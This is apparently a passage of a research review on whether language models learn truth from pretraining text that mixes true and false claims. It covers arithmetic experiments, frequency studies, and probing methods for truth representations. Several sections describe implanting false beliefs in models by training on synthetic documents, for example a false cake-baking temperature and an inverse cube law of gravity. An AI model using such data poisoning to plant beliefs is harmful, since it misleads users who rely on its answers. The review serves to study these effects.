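In one exception, the false rule added a fixed amount to the result of the opening multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability against this rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. In another exception, the problems included checks that linked one area of mathematics to another. The correct solution won 60.5% of comparisons at the same model size, up from 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov did not calculate the share of probability for that version, so some of the gain may come from the bias in the pairwise score. But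 the gain is what we would expect if false claims are harder to learn when they have to agree with other things in the text.

Krestnikov also trained models on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered. One method replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on this mixture assigned the true paragraph a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favour the truth here either.

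When the replacements were random, the models chose the true paragraph about 70% of the time. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this, because a typical paragraph had eight names to replace, and a model that only copied frequencies would choose the true paragraph in nearly every comparison. If a paragraph has only one name to replace, all the alternatives can be counted, but there were about 2,800 alternatives, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name only 5.6% of the total probability.

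The consistent replacements are also more orderly than any real myth. They rename everything at once, so the false version of the world is nearly as coherent as the true one. But someone who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon still writes correctly about where the wall is and how far away the Moon is.

### Errors a model can predict

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper argued that models favour correct answers because correct answers compress better. One rule of arithmetic takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. The current version keeps this idea as motivation but withdraws the evidence for it.

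Part of that evidence came from corpora in which each error followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The score rose almost entirely because the errors were split into more forms. Krestnikov then varied the number of constants in a single false rule from one to 64. If compression explained the advantage, the correct share should have risen as the false rule became more complicated. At 86 million parameters, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

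In a later experiment, the correct solution's share depended on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In the predictable case, each false answer was the right product plus one of ten fixed amounts, set by the last digit of a number in the problem. A model with 474 million parameters could partly learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when errors were random. The gap was similar at 3.08 billion parameters (43.7% and 56.6%).

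At 474 million parameters, the models still favoured the correct solution over the particular error that the pattern called for, giving it 65.1% of the probability between the two. Its lower share against all possible errors might mean only that the models were less sure of the arithmetic, and the two corpora also contained different problems. Still, the result suggests that the total number of false claims in a corpus is a poor guide to the harm they do. A wrong date that hundreds of pages copy from one source is easier to predict than hundreds of unrelated typing errors.

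Even the largest of these models are small by current standards, and those above a billion parameters were trained on less than half of their dataset. The advantage against random errors may also depend on the model's design, since a model with 413 million parameters and an older design scored only 51.2%. The measure also requires a list of every possible error, which researchers can rarely produce outside mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

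### When most authors are wrong

A model can give accurate answers after training on very inaccurate text. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of people and places and simulated authors who wrote about it. Each author was right about only 20% of the facts, and their mistakes were independent. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs by 100 such authors. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

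A simple count explains this result, so it is weaker support than it seems for the view that models extract truth from little evidence. For any given fact, about 20 of the 100 authors give the right answer, and the other 80 scatter across many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. When Abreu and colleagues sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to the authors' 20%. The model had learned how often people give each answer, and the experimenters recovered the truth by taking the most common one.

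The method fails when authors share a mistake, which Abreu and colleagues expect to happen often among people who are not experts on a topic. They suggest that a model can still do well if people write more about what they know. In a further simulation where each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model could reach high accuracy if there were enough authors and they mostly kept to topics they knew.

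The people who write most about a topic aren't always the ones who know it best. Astronomers write a lot about astronomy, but people who think the Earth is flat probably also write about its shape more often than most people do. The share of pages that get a topic wrong can therefore be quite different from the share of people who do.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions published in 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Krestnikov cites it as evidence that they do. Farquhar and colleagues note that models in the original study did better after a prompt describing a professor who researches each answer and avoids common myths. A model that answers better after such a prompt must already have had some of the correct information.

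In 2023, Joshi and colleagues proposed an explanation called the persona hypothesis, in which the model predicts what careful authors would write because the prompt resembles their text. Later work complicates this explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a model can learn to mark statements as true or false without any clues from style. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have found that models settle conflicts between sources by following the more frequent claim or the source that looks more trustworthy.

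### How often a fact has to appear

The clearest evidence on frequency in real training text comes from *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested OLMo-7B, an open model with a public training corpus, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, the paper counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. The correlation was already strong after 125 billion tokens.

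Such a high correlation presumably describes averages over groups of facts, because each answer is either right or wrong. The count is much less useful for predicting whether the model knows a particular fact. In English, the best simple rule was that the model recalls a fact if it appears in at least 108 documents, which was right for 82% of the facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always guessing that it knew the fact would have done nearly as well.

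Frequency in one language doesn't fully explain recall either. The model correctly recalled 384 facts in Catalan whose frequency fell below the best threshold for that language. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the same facts appear often, though this transfer worked mainly for certain kinds of fact, such as those involving names.

The test included only true facts, so it doesn't show whether a model would recall an equally frequent falsehood just as well. The results suggest that a model of this size may never learn a birth date that appears on only three pages, even if the date is truth-linked on all of them.

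Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on text that consistently supported a false claim. They tested 24 such claims, one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and the researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

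The model then often treated the false claim much like a fact it had learned in its original training. It used the claim when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept to the claim when told in a prompt that its recent training had contained something false, and when another model argued against the claim over several turns. Its activations for the claim also resembled those for true statements.

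The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

These results are strong evidence that enough consistent text can make a model accept a falsehood. The resistance to the gravity claim fits the view that models use connections between facts, since the correct law affects much other text about physics. But half of the documents in this training supported a single false claim, a far larger share than any myth has of the web.

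In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 40 false claims, varying the number of documents per claim from one to 500. They placed the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before every document. Then they tested the model by putting new false claims in the same place.

| Documents per false claim | Responses that acted on a new false claim |
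|---|---|
| Model before this training | 30% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 57% |

Adding documents beyond about 100 made little difference. But the experiment measures how readily the model agrees with a new claim in its prompt, so it can't show how many web pages in the training data would make a model accept a myth.

In another test, Sutradhar and Roger trained separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, without placing the claim in the prompt. They then used a tool that translates activations in a model's middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when a model processed other false claims, but rare when it processed the claim it had been trained on. The training had apparently changed how the model classified that claim without removing its general ability to recognise falsehoods.

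### How a marker for truth can arise

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a very simple network could learn to make this distinction. Given "The capital of France is", the network retrieves its stored answer, "Paris", and compares it with the next word in the text. If they match, parts of the two signals cancel, and the resulting activations have a smaller overall magnitude. This cancellation doesn't happen when the next word is "Rome".

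The next step in the network rescales every list of activations to the same size. After a match, rescaling strengthens the remaining signals, including the prediction for the next fact, so the network assigns more probability to what it has stored, whereas after a mismatch it spreads its probability more widely. Rescaling also separates true from false statements along a single direction, which a simple probe can find.

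Very few falsehoods were enough to produce this marker. When 99% of the passages were true, it appeared after the network had seen about a million passages, of which about 10,000 would have been false. It also appeared, more slowly, when 99.9% were true. At that proportion, the formula given earlier implies that recognising a false passage saves only about 0.01 bits on the next fact. A corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.18% of which state a falsehood, contains about 18 billion tokens of false text, far more than those 10,000 passages.

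But the network had almost nothing else to learn, and each passage was either entirely correct or entirely random, whereas a web page with one error is usually right about most other things. Ravfogel and colleagues got similar results with larger networks and ordinary English sentences, but they again paired true statements with true ones and false with false, and trained on one type of fact at a time.

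They also found a direction in Llama 3 8B that separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Pushing the model's activations towards the "true" end tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after several false sentences.

This is the best evidence that a small amount of false text can be enough for a model to represent truth. But the marker depends on the answer the model has stored, so if most pages repeat a myth, the model would mark the myth as true and the correction as false.

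### Tests of label-free methods

Even if a model represents truth separately from opinion, researchers still have to find that representation. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether contrast-consistent search and similar methods would find the truth when another feature of the text also split the examples into two groups.

In one test, a model received prompts that each contained a film review and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The methods were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed".

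In a more realistic test, the prompt included a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word describing Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

That explanation doesn't work for another test, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the example being classified. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic and always answering wrongly when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. Two simpler label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

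Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. The model's activations therefore contained the right answer, and the label-free methods failed because something else stood out more. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remain a problem, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict web text. The estimates of the two shares support them, since far more text depends on what its author believes than on facts that affect the text regardless of the author's beliefs. Training therefore rewards a model much more for representing opinions.

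Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in 2026, including some that learn from labels on easy examples and then move to harder ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to math problems, one correct and one incorrect, and marked one at random. When the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

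The tests also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than the fact-checkers' rating. A model of this size may not know whether many of these statements are true, which could explain part of the failure. None of the tests measured whether common opinion stands out more than truth.

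Another problem for these methods is that most claims in ordinary text are true. If 2% to 10% of claims on the web are false, a random sample will be at least 90% true, whereas Burns and colleagues used balanced sets. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, contrast-consistent search did much worse when all the solutions it learned from were correct than when half were. Surprisingly, it did about as well or better when they were all incorrect.

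Burns's plan for identifying a model's own view works only if confidence shows whether the model knows the answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, the methods were about equally confident on both, even though the value judgements have no factual answer.

These tests compare methods on models that were already trained, so they don't show whether a larger share of belief-independent text would make truth easier to separate from opinion. Testing that would require training otherwise similar models on corpora with different amounts of such text.
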